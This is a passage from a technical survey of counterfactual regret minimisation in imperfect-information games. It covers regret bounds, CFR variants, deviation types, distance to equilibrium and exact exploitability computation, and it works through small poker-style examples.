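The same holds for Player 2 with the roles exchanged. The two players' payoffs add up to zero in every round, so they cancel when we add the two regrets. This leaves the sum of the two best-response payoffs, which is also the sum of the deviation gains at the average profile. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) states that the sum of the regrets divided by T equals exactly this sum of deviation gains. If each average regret is at most ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by leaving the average profile.

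The argument requires a game that is both two-player and zero-sum. If the game is not zero-sum, the players' payoffs do not cancel. With three players, each payoff term contains a product of two opponents' weights, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. A player with low regret in such a game has still done nearly as well as any fixed policy would have against what the others actually did, but the average profile may be far from equilibrium.

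### Averaging by own reach

The proof averages realization weights. Averaging action probabilities instead gives a different policy. Suppose a player enters with probability 0.9 and then plays A in one round, and enters with probability 0.1 and then plays B in the next.

| | Enter | Enter, A | Enter, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in round 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Weights in round 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
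| Average weights | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

After entering, the average policy plays A with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The plain average of the action probabilities is 0.5, which gives too much influence to a round in which the player hardly ever got that far. The general formula for the average probability of action a at information set I, from Zinkevich and colleagues, weights each round by own reach:

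Σ r_i^t(I) · σ^t(a) / Σ r_i^t(I), with both sums over the rounds.

In the small game, suppose A is calling, B is folding, and Player 2 bluffs with one weak hand in three. Player 1's payoff is then ec/2, which is 0.45 in the first round and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.225. The correct average policy, with e = 0.5 and c = 0.9, also gives 0.225, while the plain average, with e = c = 0.5, gives only 0.125.

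The averaging formula is an instance of Kuhn's theorem. Picking a past round at random and playing that round's policy is a mixed strategy, and averaging the policies, weighted by the player's own reach probabilities, gives a single policy equivalent to it. The formula leaves out the other players' reach probabilities because the equivalence must hold whatever the opponents do.

### Regret at one information set

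The number of complete plans is usually far too large for a player to track the regret of each one. In 2007, Zinkevich and colleagues showed that a player can instead keep a separate account at every information set. The counterfactual regret of an action a at information set I is the sum of its counterfactual advantages over the rounds. In terms of conditional values it is

R_I(a) = Σ r_-i^t(I) · [Q^t(I, a) − Q^t(I)],

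where Q^t(I) is the average of the conditional values under round t's policy. The immediate counterfactual regret at I, written R_I, is the largest of these sums over the available actions.

Others' reach must stay inside the sum because it changes from round to round. Dividing by it would give every round the same weight, however often the others' play led to the decision. In the two rounds above, the counterfactual gains from calling add up to the regret of 0.175, whereas the conditional gains, as shown earlier, favour folding. If Player 2 kept alternating between the two bluffing rates, a player who minimised regret in conditional values would end up folding and earn 0.0875 less per round than by always calling.

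The player's own reach probability, by contrast, is not part of the sum. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it is left out so that updates do not vanish at information sets that are rarely reached. This is correct when they are rarely reached because of the player's own policy. When the cause is the other players' policies or chance, the updates are still small.

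### Why local regrets bound the total

Zinkevich and colleagues' central theorem is that, with perfect recall, a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive immediate regrets:

R_i ≤ Σ max(R_I, 0), summed over all of i's information sets.

The proof uses the full regret F(I), which is the most counterfactual value at I that the player could have gained over all rounds by changing policy at I and at every later information set.

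1. Some best continuation from I takes a single action a at I. Its gain consists of what the player gets by taking a and then returning to each round's old policy, plus what the player gets by also improving later decisions. Summed over the rounds, the part from taking a is at most R_I.
2. The part from later decisions is the sum of the gains at the information sets that can come next after a. Perfect recall is essential here, because it ensures that every history in such a set I′ has passed through I and then a. If some histories in I′ had bypassed I, F(I′) would include gains that have nothing to do with the decision at I.
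3. The gain at each next set I′ is at most F(I′). Replacing negative terms with zero and including the sets that follow other actions can only raise the total, so F(I) ≤ R_I + Σ max(F(I′), 0), summed over all the sets that can come next after I.
4. The same inequality applies to each I′, and then to the sets after it. With perfect recall no path meets an information set twice, so this process ends. The sets below one I′ also never overlap with those below another, so each immediate regret enters the total only once.
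5. If the player moves first in the game, F at the opening set is the total regret. Otherwise, one can add a dummy decision with a single action at the start.

Zinkevich and colleagues mention perfect recall only where they rule out overlaps, but their step 2 formula for the others' reach of I′ also depends on it.

The exact identity for a change of policy gives a shorter proof and a tighter bound. A fixed comparison policy σ* has the same own reach r_i*(I) in every round, so r_i*(I) can be moved outside the sum over rounds, and the gain from σ* is at most Σ r_i*(I) · R_I. Zhang and colleagues use this version. The two bounds differ when the players repeat the equilibrium of the modified small game in which Player 1 stays out but would wrongly fold to a bet. Player 1 has no overall regret, but the immediate regret at the bet grows by 5/16 per round. The original theorem's bound includes all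 of this immediate regret. The tighter bound is zero because it multiplies the immediate regret by the own reach of the best fixed policy, which never enters.

The recursive proof also bounds the full regret at every information set, including those that the player's own policy avoids.

### Regret matching

Any method that keeps regret low in a single repeated decision can run separately at each information set. Zinkevich and colleagues chose regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had published in 2000. The player gives each action a probability proportional to its accumulated regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no action has positive regret, the player gives all actions the same probability. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies this rule to the counterfactual regrets at every information set.

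A short calculation bounds the regret of regret matching. R⁺(a) is the positive part of the accumulated regret of action a, and g(a) is the regret that the next round adds. The player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to R⁺(a). The average of g under those probabilities is zero, because g(a) is the payoff of a minus the average payoff under the same probabilities. Therefore Σ R⁺(a) · g(a) = 0. When we square R⁺(a) + g(a) and add over the actions, the cross terms sum to zero, so the sum of the squared positive regrets grows by at most Σ g(a)² in a round. If no payoff difference exceeds Δ and there are |A| actions, that is at most |A|Δ². After T rounds the sum of squares is at most T|A|Δ², so no single regret can exceed Δ√(|A|T).

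Adding these limits over player i's information sets and dividing by T bounds the average regret by

Δ · (number of i's information sets) · √|A| / √T,

where |A| is now the largest number of actions at any of those sets. The bound holds for any number of players and whatever the others do. Halving it takes four times as many rounds.

The small game shows how the policies themselves behave. Let both players start with equal probabilities everywhere and update at the same time:

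| Round | Enter | Call | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 4 to 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 | 1 | 14/15 | 0 |

In round 1, calling has a counterfactual value of 1/4 and folding has a value of −5/8, so the regret for calling rises by 7/16 and the regret for folding falls by the same amount. Player 1 then always calls. Player 2 bluffs with every weak hand in round 2, loses heavily, and soon stops. Player 1 should fold against an opponent who never bluffs, but folding did so badly in round 2 that its accumulated regret becomes positive only after round 13. The current policies overshoot the equilibrium in this way, and the guarantee covers only their averages.

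### Fewer rounds for poker

The general bound grows with the number of information sets, which in poker is enormous. Zinkevich and colleagues tightened it by taking chance into account. At an information set that chance reaches with probability p, the counterfactual values of two actions can differ by at most pΔ, so the bound on the regret there shrinks by the same factor. In poker, all the betting is public. For any given betting sequence, the player's information sets differ only in the cards, and their chance probabilities add up to 1. The average regret is therefore at most

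(Δ/√T) · Σ √|A(B)|, summed over the betting sequences B after which the player acts,

where A(B) is the set of actions available after B. The number of card classes has dropped out.

In Kuhn's three-card poker, Player 1 has six information sets but only two betting sequences at which to act, and payoffs range from −2 to 2. The general bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 after about 11.5 million rounds, and the refined bound guarantees it after 1.28 million. In practice, a game this small needs far fewer rounds. Dividing the cards more finely still makes each round slower, because the algorithm has to visit every history.

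For two-player limit hold'em, Zinkevich and colleagues saved time by dealing one random pair of card-class sequences per round instead of going through them all. They sorted the cards into ten classes at each stage, which reduced the game from roughly 9 × 10^17 states to 1.65 trillion. The simplified game was still about a hundred times larger than those earlier methods had handled. Two billion rounds took just under 14 days on four processors and produced a policy with an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand in the simplified game. After 200 million rounds, exploitability was already below 13 thousandths, although the algorithm had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average.

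The finer models also played better in the full game. The program with ten classes beat the one with five by 20 thousandths of a small bet per hand. Against four programs from the 2006 computer poker competition, the version with eight classes won 385 thousandths per hand on average, compared with 336 for an earlier program that also approximated an equilibrium.

### What current variants achieve

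Researchers have since found much faster versions. Zhang and colleagues write that the regret-matching family contributed to the leading poker programs and to the 2015 solution of two-player limit hold'em. Oskari Tammelin's CFR+, from 2014, makes one simple change: it resets negative accumulated regrets to zero after every round. An action that did badly long ago can then return to play as soon as it does well. In the small game, Player 1 would start folding in round 5 instead of round 14, and in round 5 would call with probability 7/11, close to the equilibrium rate of 2/3. Other variants discount old regrets or predict the next round's values. Many also give later rounds more weight in the average policy, in addition to weighting by the player's own reach probability.

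The variant that usually does best in practice, predictive CFR+, can converge at a rate of only 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, even in a game with three actions per player. For years, the methods with 1/T guarantees were slower on large games. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds at a rate of 1/√T, but only ten times as many at 1/T. Zhang and colleagues constructed a version of regret matching with a 1/T guarantee for the average policy. In extensive-form games, the guarantee requires an equilibrium in which each player's own reach is positive at all of that player's information sets. The constant in front of 1/T also depends on the smallest of those reach probabilities, so the bound can be weak when that probability is small.

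They compared four algorithms on six small games, including Kuhn poker, liar's dice and a version of Battleship. No algorithm was best throughout. For several of them, the error of the latest, unaveraged policy fell by a roughly constant factor per round, much faster than 1/T. Updating the players in turn usually worked better than updating them simultaneously, but for the two algorithms that Zhang and colleagues had designed, the difference was small and occasionally reversed. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026) examines the effect of updating in turn and cites separate work on why the latest policy converges so fast.

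*GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speed-up from compiling the game to run on graphics processors. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model rewrites three parts of the CFR program: how it accumulates regrets, how it turns them into a policy, and how it weights each round in the average.

When payoffs change, old rounds continue to influence the average policy. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, therefore aim to make the current policy converge instead of the average. Their method raises an action's probability in proportion to its positive advantage and multiplies each update by others' reach. When they changed the bet size in Kuhn poker during training, it stayed closer to equilibrium than the leading alternative. Their convergence proof assumes that reach probabilities stay above a fixed positive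 number, on the grounds that the method never gives an action zero probability. But an action's probability can stay positive while shrinking towards zero, and it must do so if the policy converges to an equilibrium that gives the action zero probability.

### Deviations that depend on a recommendation

Outside two-player zero-sum games, the rounds of play say more than their averages do. Imagine a mediator who picks one past round at random, draws a complete plan for each player from that round's policies, and recommends it to them privately. The players' recommendations are then correlated, because they come from the same round. A player's average regret is the most they could gain by ignoring the recommendation and always using one fixed plan. Morrill and colleagues compare this with other ways of departing from a recommendation:

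- An external deviation ignores the recommendation from the start and plays a fixed plan.
- A causal deviation follows the recommendation until the player reaches a chosen information set, and then plays a fixed plan for the rest of the game.
- An action deviation changes one action and then goes back to following the recommendation.
- A counterfactual deviation plays from the start to reach a chosen information set, picks an action there, and follows the recommendation from then on.

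Causal, action and counterfactual deviations may also depend on the action recommended at the point of change. Morrill and colleagues call a deviation "informed" if it depends on that recommendation and "blind" if it does not.

A player who deviates can benefit from following later recommendations. In one game, Player 1 privately chooses normal or better seats for two people at no extra cost, and then both players simultaneously choose between two events. They get nothing unless they pick the same event. With normal seats, Player 1 earns 2 at the preferred event and 1 at the other, and better seats add 1 to either. The mediator recommends normal seats and sends both players to one event or the other with equal probability, which gives Player 1 an average of 1.5. Choosing better seats and then following the event recommendation raises this to 2.5. Action and counterfactual deviations both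 allow this. An external or causal deviation that takes the better seats must also fix the event in advance, so the players meet only half the time and Player 1 gets at most 1.5.

Earlier recommendations can be just as informative. In another game, Player 1 privately sets a goal of matching or not matching Player 2's coin, and then both choose heads or tails. The mediator recommends "match" only in rounds where Player 2 will play tails, but then tells Player 1 to play heads. Player 1 could win every time by following the first recommendation and playing tails whenever it was "match". A counterfactual deviation cannot exploit this, because it would choose "match" in every round and so discard the information in the recommendation.

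CFR has the same limitation. Morrill and colleagues tested it on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties count as losses and Player 1, after choosing an action, also predicts whether Player 2 played rock. Correctly predicting rock earns a bonus, and correctly predicting not-rock earns a third of it. Players who learn this game usually settle into a cycle that avoids ties, with the six other outcomes equally common. Player 2 then plays rock in a third of all rounds, but never when Player 1 does. Counterfactual regret omits the player's own reach probability, so it scores a prediction made after rock as if Player 1 had played rock in every round. On that basis, predicting rock earns an average of 1/3 of the bonus, and predicting not-rock earns only 2/9. But in the rounds where Player 1 does play rock, predicting rock is always wrong. In the experiments, the gain available from causal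 and action deviations stopped shrinking as CFR continued.

The right weight for each round therefore depends on the deviation. Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, multiply the counterfactual advantage at an information set I by the probability of those of the player's own earlier actions that the deviation leaves to the recommendation:

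| Deviation | Play before the change at I | Extra weight in each round |
|---|---|---|
| External or counterfactual | Ignores the recommendation | 1 |
| Action | Follows the recommendation all the way to I | Own reach of I |
| Causal, starting at an earlier set J | Follows it to J, then ignores it | Own reach of J |

With a weight of 1 this is ordinary counterfactual regret. With own reach of I it is regret in trajectory values.

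### The correction about counterfactual deviations

Counterfactual deviations are attractive because there are so few of them. In Kuhn's poker, Player 1 has 64 external deviations, one for each complete plan, but only 12 blind counterfactual ones, one for each action at each of six information sets. In the 2021 versions of two papers, Morrill and colleagues wrote that a player who cannot gain from any counterfactual deviation cannot gain from any external one either. Revan MacQueen found a counterexample, and Morrill and colleagues corrected both papers in 2022, but the corrected version of *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* still repeats the claim in one sentence.

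The counterexample uses MacQueen's game, described earlier. Player 1 first stops or continues. If Player 1 continues, Player 2 goes left or right, and Player 1 sees which and then takes a good or a bad action. The mediator always tells Player 1 to stop, and to take the bad action on either side if play continues. Player 2 goes left in half of the rounds and right in the other half. Continuing increases Player 1's payoff only if Player 1 also switches to the good action on both sides. A counterfactual deviation can change actions along only one path, so it can switch on at most one side and is not profitable, but the external deviation that continues and takes the good action on both sides gains 1.

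The missing condition is observable sequential rationality, which requires that no deviation be profitable when measured from any information set, with each round weighted by others' reach. The condition fails in MacQueen's game because the good action has an average counterfactual advantage of 2 on each side. If the mediator recommended the good action on both sides, merely continuing would be a profitable counterfactual deviation. Morrill and colleagues prove in general that if blind counterfactual deviations gain nothing from any information set, external deviations gain nothing either, and that if the counterfactual gains shrink as play goes on, so do the external ones.

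CFR satisfies the stronger condition in the long run because it drives down regret at every information set, including those its policy avoids. The correction affects claims about play in which only counterfactual deviations from the start of the game have been ruled out. It does not affect the 2007 theorem, whose proof bounds external regret directly.

A correlated equilibrium can also lack observable sequential rationality. In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by changing the recommended plan in any way, a requirement so strong that finding such an equilibrium is generally intractable in large extensive-form games. But these gains are measured over the whole game. In the modified small game, the profile in which Player 1 stays out while planning a mistaken fold is a Nash equilibrium, and therefore a correlated one, even though calling would gain 5/16 when measured from the bet.

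Morrill and colleagues generalised CFR into extensive-form regret minimisation, which guards against more kinds of deviation at once by tracking regrets under several of the weights in the table. Its strongest practical version guards against deviations that follow the recommendation for a while, depart from it, and then follow it again. The number of such deviations grows in proportion to the number of information sets and the length of the game, while the number of complete plans grows exponentially. In their benchmark games, guarding against stronger deviations usually earned more. Where they could also guard against every deviation that changes actions set by set, the practical version often did nearly as well.

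## Bounding how far a policy is from equilibrium

Regret measures a whole run of play. Often, though, there is only one policy to judge, such as the final output of a training program, and the evidence about it is local, showing that another action would have been slightly better at a particular information set. The one-step gain g(I) measures this local improvement. It is the most a player can add to the conditional value at information set I by switching to a single action there and then returning to the current policy. Whether small one-step gains guarantee a small deviation gain depends on where they are small and how they are averaged.

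### Small errors at every information set

If g(I) is at most δ at every information set the player could reach given chance and the other players' policies, then the deviation gain is at most δL, where L is the largest number of decisions the player makes on any path.

The proof starts from the deviation identity, in which a new policy σ′ gains Σ r_i′(I) · A_I(σ′). The counterfactual advantage A_I(σ′) is r_-i(I) times the advantage in conditional value, which is at most g(I). Therefore

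gain ≤ Σ r_i′(I) · r_-i(I) · g(I) ≤ δ · Σ r_i′(I) · r_-i(I).

Each product in the last sum is the probability of reaching I when the player uses σ′ and the others keep their policies. No path visits an information set twice, so these probabilities add up to the expected number of decisions the player makes under σ′, which cannot exceed L. If the others' policies make I unreachable, then r_-i(I) = 0, so errors at I do not affect the bound.

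In the small game, let Player 2 bluff with one weak hand in three, while Player 1 stays out and would fold to a bet. Player 1's one-step gain is 0 at the entry decision and 1 when facing a bet. With δ = 1 and L = 2, the bound is 2, four times the true gain of 1/2. The bound is loose here because Player 1 errs at only one of the two decisions and, after entering, faces a bet only half the time. But a player who makes ten decisions in a row and loses δ at each can gain 10δ by correcting them all, so no bound smaller than Lδ would work for every game.

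The bound does not grow with the number of information sets. In Kuhn's three-card poker, Player 1 acts at most twice, so the bound is 2δ, and it stays 2δ with a larger deck. If we knew only that every counterfactual gain was at most δ, we would have to add δ for each set that the new policy plays to reach. A Player 1 who always passes first has an own reach of 1 at all six sets, so the bound would be 6δ and would grow with the deck. But a limit on conditional gains is harder to meet, because the same limit applies to the opening move and to a decision that comes up once in a million games.

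### Errors averaged over the policy's own play

Checking every information set of a large game is impractical. It is easier to have the policy play many games and add up the one-step gains at the decisions it meets. The expected total per game is

m = Σ r(I) · g(I), summed over the player's information sets.

The weights are now full reach probabilities, so m is 0 for the policy that stays out and would fold, even though the deviation gain is 1/2.

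Occasional entry does not solve the problem. If Player 1 enters with probability e and always folds, the numbers are:

| Entry probability e | Measured error m | Deviation gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A bound based on m must account for how much more often a deviator might reach each set. Let κ be the largest ratio r_i′(I)/r_i(I) of the deviator's own reach to the current policy's. The others' reach is the same under both policies, so the deviation gain is at most κm. In the table, κ is 1/e, and κm is exactly 0.5 in each of the first three rows. Since κ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed multiple of m bounds the deviation gain in all games.

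Forced exploration bounds κ. If the policy gives every action a probability of at least γ, its own reach after k decisions is at least γ^k, so κ is at most 1/γ^k. With γ = 0.01, this bound is 100 after one decision and ten billion after five. Liu and colleagues make their policies explore at every information set for a similar reason. Their convergence guarantee is for a modified game that includes the forced exploration, and that game's solution can differ from an equilibrium of the original game.

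Policy gradient methods use the same weights, so they can stall far from a best response. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) gives a gradient formula in which the factor r(I) multiplies the effect of a change at I.

Another remedy is to leave the player's own reach out of the weights. Own reach is never more than 1 and one-step gains are never negative, so the deviation gain is at most Σ r_-i(I) · g(I). For the policy that stays out and would fold, this bound is 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, which is exactly the deviation gain. However, to estimate the sum from play, an evaluator has to steer the player towards information sets that the policy avoids.

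### From the total back to single decisions

Bounds in the other direction are weaker. Changing the policy at I alone gains at most r(I) · g(I), so if no change of policy gains more than ε, then

g(I) ≤ ε / r(I).

The one-step gain is at most 2ε at an information set that play reaches half the time. It can be as high as 1,000ε at a set that play reaches once in a thousand games, and it has no limit at a set that play never reaches.

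In the modified small game, where staying out yields 1/2, the one-step gain comes close to this limit. Suppose Player 2 bluffs with one weak hand in four, and Player 1 enters with probability e and always folds to a bet. Player 1's best strategy is to stay out, which yields 3/8 more than entering and folding to any bet, so the deviation gain is 3e/8. Play reaches the bet with probability 7e/16. For every positive e, the one-step gain there is therefore at most 6/7, and the actual gain from calling is 5/7. If Player 1 enters once in a hundred games, the deviation gain is below 0.004, although folding to a bet loses more than 0.7 units each time compared with calling.

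A small deviation gain is therefore good evidence about frequent decisions but poor evidence about rare ones. It is even weaker evidence if the policy is later used against an opponent who steers play towards the rare decisions.

### Why one player's errors depend on the other's policy

The bounds so far hold the other players' policies fixed. When another player's policy changes, the weights on the histories in the first player's information sets change too, and a decision that was correct can become a mistake.

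Suppose Player 1 always enters and calls, and Player 2 bluffs with one weak hand in three. Player 1's one-step gains are both 0, but Player 2 can improve by never bluffing, because a bluff against someone who always calls loses two units and a check loses one. Once Player 2 stops bluffing, every bet means a strong hand, so Player 1's one-step gain from folding rises from 0 to 1 even though Player 1's policy has not changed. Player 1's deviation gain rises from 0 to 1/4 and Player 2's falls from 1/4 to 0, so their sum is still 1/4.

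A small change in the opponent's policy can greatly change conditional values. Counterfactual values change in proportion to the opponent's realization weights, but conditional values are also divided by r_-i(I), which may be very small. Suppose chance deals Player 2 a strong hand only once in a thousand games and Player 2 never bluffs. A bet then always means a strong hand, and calling is one unit worse than folding. If Player 2 starts bluffing with one weak hand in a thousand, about half of all bets are bluffs, and calling becomes about one unit better than folding. The counterfactual advantage of calling over folding changes only from −0.001 to about 0.002.

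So the players' local errors all have to come from the same profile, and can't be certified one at a time and then combined.

In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability depends only on the policy being evaluated, because it assumes the worst-case opponent. However, finding one such opponent and checking the policy's one-step gains against it can reject an equilibrium policy. If Player 1 always enters and calls with probability 2/3, Player 2 does equally well with any bluffing rate, so never bluffing is a best response. Against that best response, Player 1's one-step gain from always folding is 2/3. Yet Player 1's original policy is unexploitable, while Player 2 could exploit always folding by bluffing every time.

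Exploitability descent, an algorithm by Lockhart and colleagues, deals with this by changing policies gradually. In every round, it computes a best response to each player's current policy, then moves that policy a little towards whatever does better against the best response. The steps shrink over time. For two-player zero-sum games, Lockhart and colleagues prove that the resulting sequence contains approximate equilibrium policies.

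### Close in payoff, far apart in policy

A policy can be nearly unexploitable and still look quite different from any equilibrium policy. In the modified small game, suppose Player 1 stays out and Player 2 bluffs with probability 1/9. This is an equilibrium whatever Player 1 would do when facing a bet. A policy that always calls and one that always folds differ as much as possible in their response to a bet, but here both have a deviation gain of 0. They also have identical realization weights, because Player 1 never enters.

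Distance in realization weights is therefore the more natural measure. If both players' weights are within d of an equilibrium, the payoff gap, which is the sum of their deviation gains, is at most a constant times d, because payoffs are linear in each player's weights. *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025) gives such a bound for games in which players choose quantum states instead of probabilities. It calls a small payoff gap a weak approximation and a short distance a strong one.

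The converse requires what mathematicians call an error bound. In the original small game we can work it out by hand. The only equilibrium has Player 1 entering and calling with probability 2/3, and Player 2 bluffing with probability 1/9. If only the calling rate c or the bluffing rate b is wrong, the policy's exploitability is:

| Error | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Player 1 calls too often | (c − 2/3)/4 |
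| Player 1 calls too rarely | 2(2/3 − c) |
| Player 2 bluffs too often | 3(b − 1/9)/4 |
| Player 2 bluffs too rarely | 3(1/9 − b)/2 |

An exploitability of 0.01 thus allows Player 1 to call 4 percentage points too often, but only half a point too rarely.

Every two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall has a similar bound. As *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* states, there is a constant C > 0 such that

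sum of deviation gains ≥ C × distance to the nearest equilibrium,

with distance measured in realization weights. *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles* (2023) presents a closely related condition, saddle-point metric subregularity, which holds because the sets of possible weights have flat faces and finitely many corners. The sets of quantum states are curved. A bound still exists for every quantum game, but the distance may shrink only like a fractional power of the payoff gap, and the linear form is guaranteed only under an extra condition on the equilibrium.

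The constant depends on the game and can be tiny. Suppose chance starts the small game with probability 0.001 and otherwise ends play at once with a payoff of 0. All the exploitabilities in the table shrink a thousandfold, while the players' own weights stay the same. Always calling now has an exploitability of only 0.00008, so a solver that stops at an exploitability of 0.0001 may return a policy that calls every time.

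Moving from weights back to action probabilities adds another division. If each of the player's weights is within d of its equilibrium value, an action probability at I can be off by up to 2d / r_i*(I), where r_i*(I) is the equilibrium policy's own reach of I. To see this for the calling rate, write x for the present weights and x* for the equilibrium ones:

c − c* = [x(enter, call) − x*(enter, call)] / x*(enter) + c · [x*(enter) − x(enter)] / x*(enter).

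Each bracket is at most d in size, and c is at most 1. Combining the two steps shows that a payoff gap of ε guarantees only that the action probabilities at I are within 2ε / (C · r_i*(I)) of equilibrium. There is no guarantee at information sets that the equilibrium policy avoids.

### A divergence weighted by own reach

Learning algorithms need a measure of the difference between two policies, for example to keep each update small. A plain sum of differences in action probabilities would count every information set equally. Lee, Kroer and Luo (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games*, study algorithms that weight each set by own reach instead. For policies σ* and σ, one such measure is

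D(σ*, σ) = Σ α_I · r_i*(I) · KL(σ*(I), σ(I)), summed over the player's information sets.

The α_I are positive constants chosen by the designer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it equals Σ σ*(a) · ln(σ*(a)/σ(a)), where the sum is over the actions a at I.

If two policies both enter the small game with probability 0.1, but one calls a bet with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/2, the divergence between their calling rates is about 0.057. With α_I = 1, the decision when facing a bet contributes a tenth of that to D. If both policies always stay out, D is zero however they would respond to a bet.

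*Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* shows that a variant of this measure, with suitable constants, is a weighted sum of divergences between reach probabilities in an artificial environment that spreads play evenly over the player's information sets. Each divergence compares two policies that agree up to some decision and differ at that decision.

The order of the two policies matters because D takes its weights from the first. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared both orders of the KL divergence as penalties that pull a learning policy towards a reference policy. The usual order, with the learning policy first, did at least as well in most of the benchmark games, but the reverse order did better in Leduc poker, a small poker game with two rounds of betting.

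Weighting by own reach makes the algorithms efficient, because a large update splits into small ones that the computer can solve one information set at a time, starting from the player's last decisions. It also ensures that, with suitable constants, D is at least half the squared distance between the weights. Lee and colleagues bound D from above by a constant times the distance, divided by the smallest product of an equilibrium weight and the matching current weight. If both weights are 0.01, the divisor is 0.0001.

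Such constants also enter the rates at which policies approach equilibrium. Lee and colleagues prove that if the equilibrium is unique, the distance for one algorithm based on D shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. This factor depends on the game and may be very close to 1. *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* drops the uniqueness assumption and proves a rate of roughly 1/T for both payoff gap and distance, though only the rate for distance depends on C. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) uses smoothed analysis, which studies games after a small random change to their payoffs instead of the worst possible game.

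Researchers often ignore the step sizes that these proofs require. Lee and colleagues used a much larger step size in Leduc poker because the theoretical one took too many rounds to show any improvement. They point out that the guarantee may no longer hold as a result.

### Computing exploitability exactly

Local errors and distances are indirect evidence, so researchers prefer to compute the deviation gains directly when the game is small enough. For each player, a program computes the other players' reach probability for every history, multiplies each terminal payoff by the corresponding probability, and finds a best response by working backwards from the player's last decisions. At each information set, it must sum each action's values over all the histories before picking the best action. Choosing the best action at each history separately would let the player act on hidden cards and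 overstate the gain.

Li and Huang (2026) say in *When Are We Near Nash?* that one such pass per player takes about as much computation as one round of a solver that stores a policy for every information set. Ganzfried instead computes the best response in three-player poker by solving a linear program in realization weights. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses linear programs, and reports the average deviation gain over the players.

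Neural networks do not store a table of action probabilities, so they must first be queried for them. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains a policy on a learned model of the game, queries the network at every information set of the real game and then computes exact best responses to the resulting policy. Evaluating the policy in the learned model would have hidden any errors in that model.

Until recently, most researchers could compute exploitability only for very small games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released programs that compute it for five larger ones: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games have between 236 million and 29 billion states and between 6 and 27 million information sets. The computation takes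 roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware. To save memory, the programs work with sequences instead of the full tree and generate payoffs as needed. For the board games, they also divide the 81 possible openings among parallel processes.

Rudolph and colleagues argue that the usual substitutes, tests on tiny games and head-to-head matches, are poor. A learner in a tiny game meets the same few information sets repeatedly and has to get their probabilities exactly right, whereas in a large game it must play well at sets it has never seen. Head-to-head matches may not give a consistent ranking, since A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

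Rudolph and colleagues computed exact figures for more than 7,000 training runs and found that specialised methods based on best responses or counterfactual regret did no better than general-purpose policy gradient methods, and mostly did worse. This is surprising because gradients do little to change play at rarely reached information sets. They tuned the policy gradient methods with stronger than usual rewards for randomness, which keep the policy using more actions. They caution that four of the five games are rather similar and that all runs stopped after 10 million steps.

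A reported exploitability can also depend on which policy the researchers chose to evaluate. Li and Huang examine a benchmark that reports the lowest deviation gain at any checkpoint during training. In their runs, one method's deviation gain often rose tenfold after reaching its minimum, so the final policy was much weaker than the one scored. Finding the best checkpoint requires evaluating every checkpoint exactly.

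### Upper bounds from a solver's own records

Li and Huang's alternative is to bound the deviation gain with numbers that a regret-based solver already keeps. In a two-player game, player i's deviation gain at the average profile equals

average regret + (average payoff over the rounds − payoff at the average profile).

This follows from the earlier link between regret and the best response to the opponent's average policy. Replacing the regret with the sum of positive counterfactual regrets gives an upper bound we can compute without finding a best response. In a zero-sum game, the two players' bracketed terms cancel when we add their deviation gains, but in other games we have to calculate them.

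An earlier method replaced the bracket with a penalty based on the KL divergence between actual play and independent play by the average policies. The penalty uses the square root of the divergence, so a divergence of one billionth still adds about 0.00004 times the largest payoff. On Li and Huang's benchmark, the resulting bound was typically about 1,300 times the true gain.

With three or more players, the record of play can fail to show that the average policies are far from equilibrium. Li and Huang describe a three-player game in which all regrets and the KL divergence are zero, yet one player can gain 1/2 by deviating. A simple game has the same properties. Player 1 stays out for a payoff of 0, or enters and wins 1 if Players 2 and 3 choose different sides of a coin. Players 2 and 3 always get 0. Player 1 stays out in both of two rounds, and the other two would both have chosen heads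 in the first round and tails in the second, so entering would have earned nothing in either round. But the average policies of Players 2 and 3 choose heads and tails independently with probability 1/2 each, so entering against them earns 1/2. Because Player 1 never enters, the record of play doesn't show that the other players' policies were correlated. Li and Huang therefore measure the correlation in the opponents' policies directly and add its effect to the bound.

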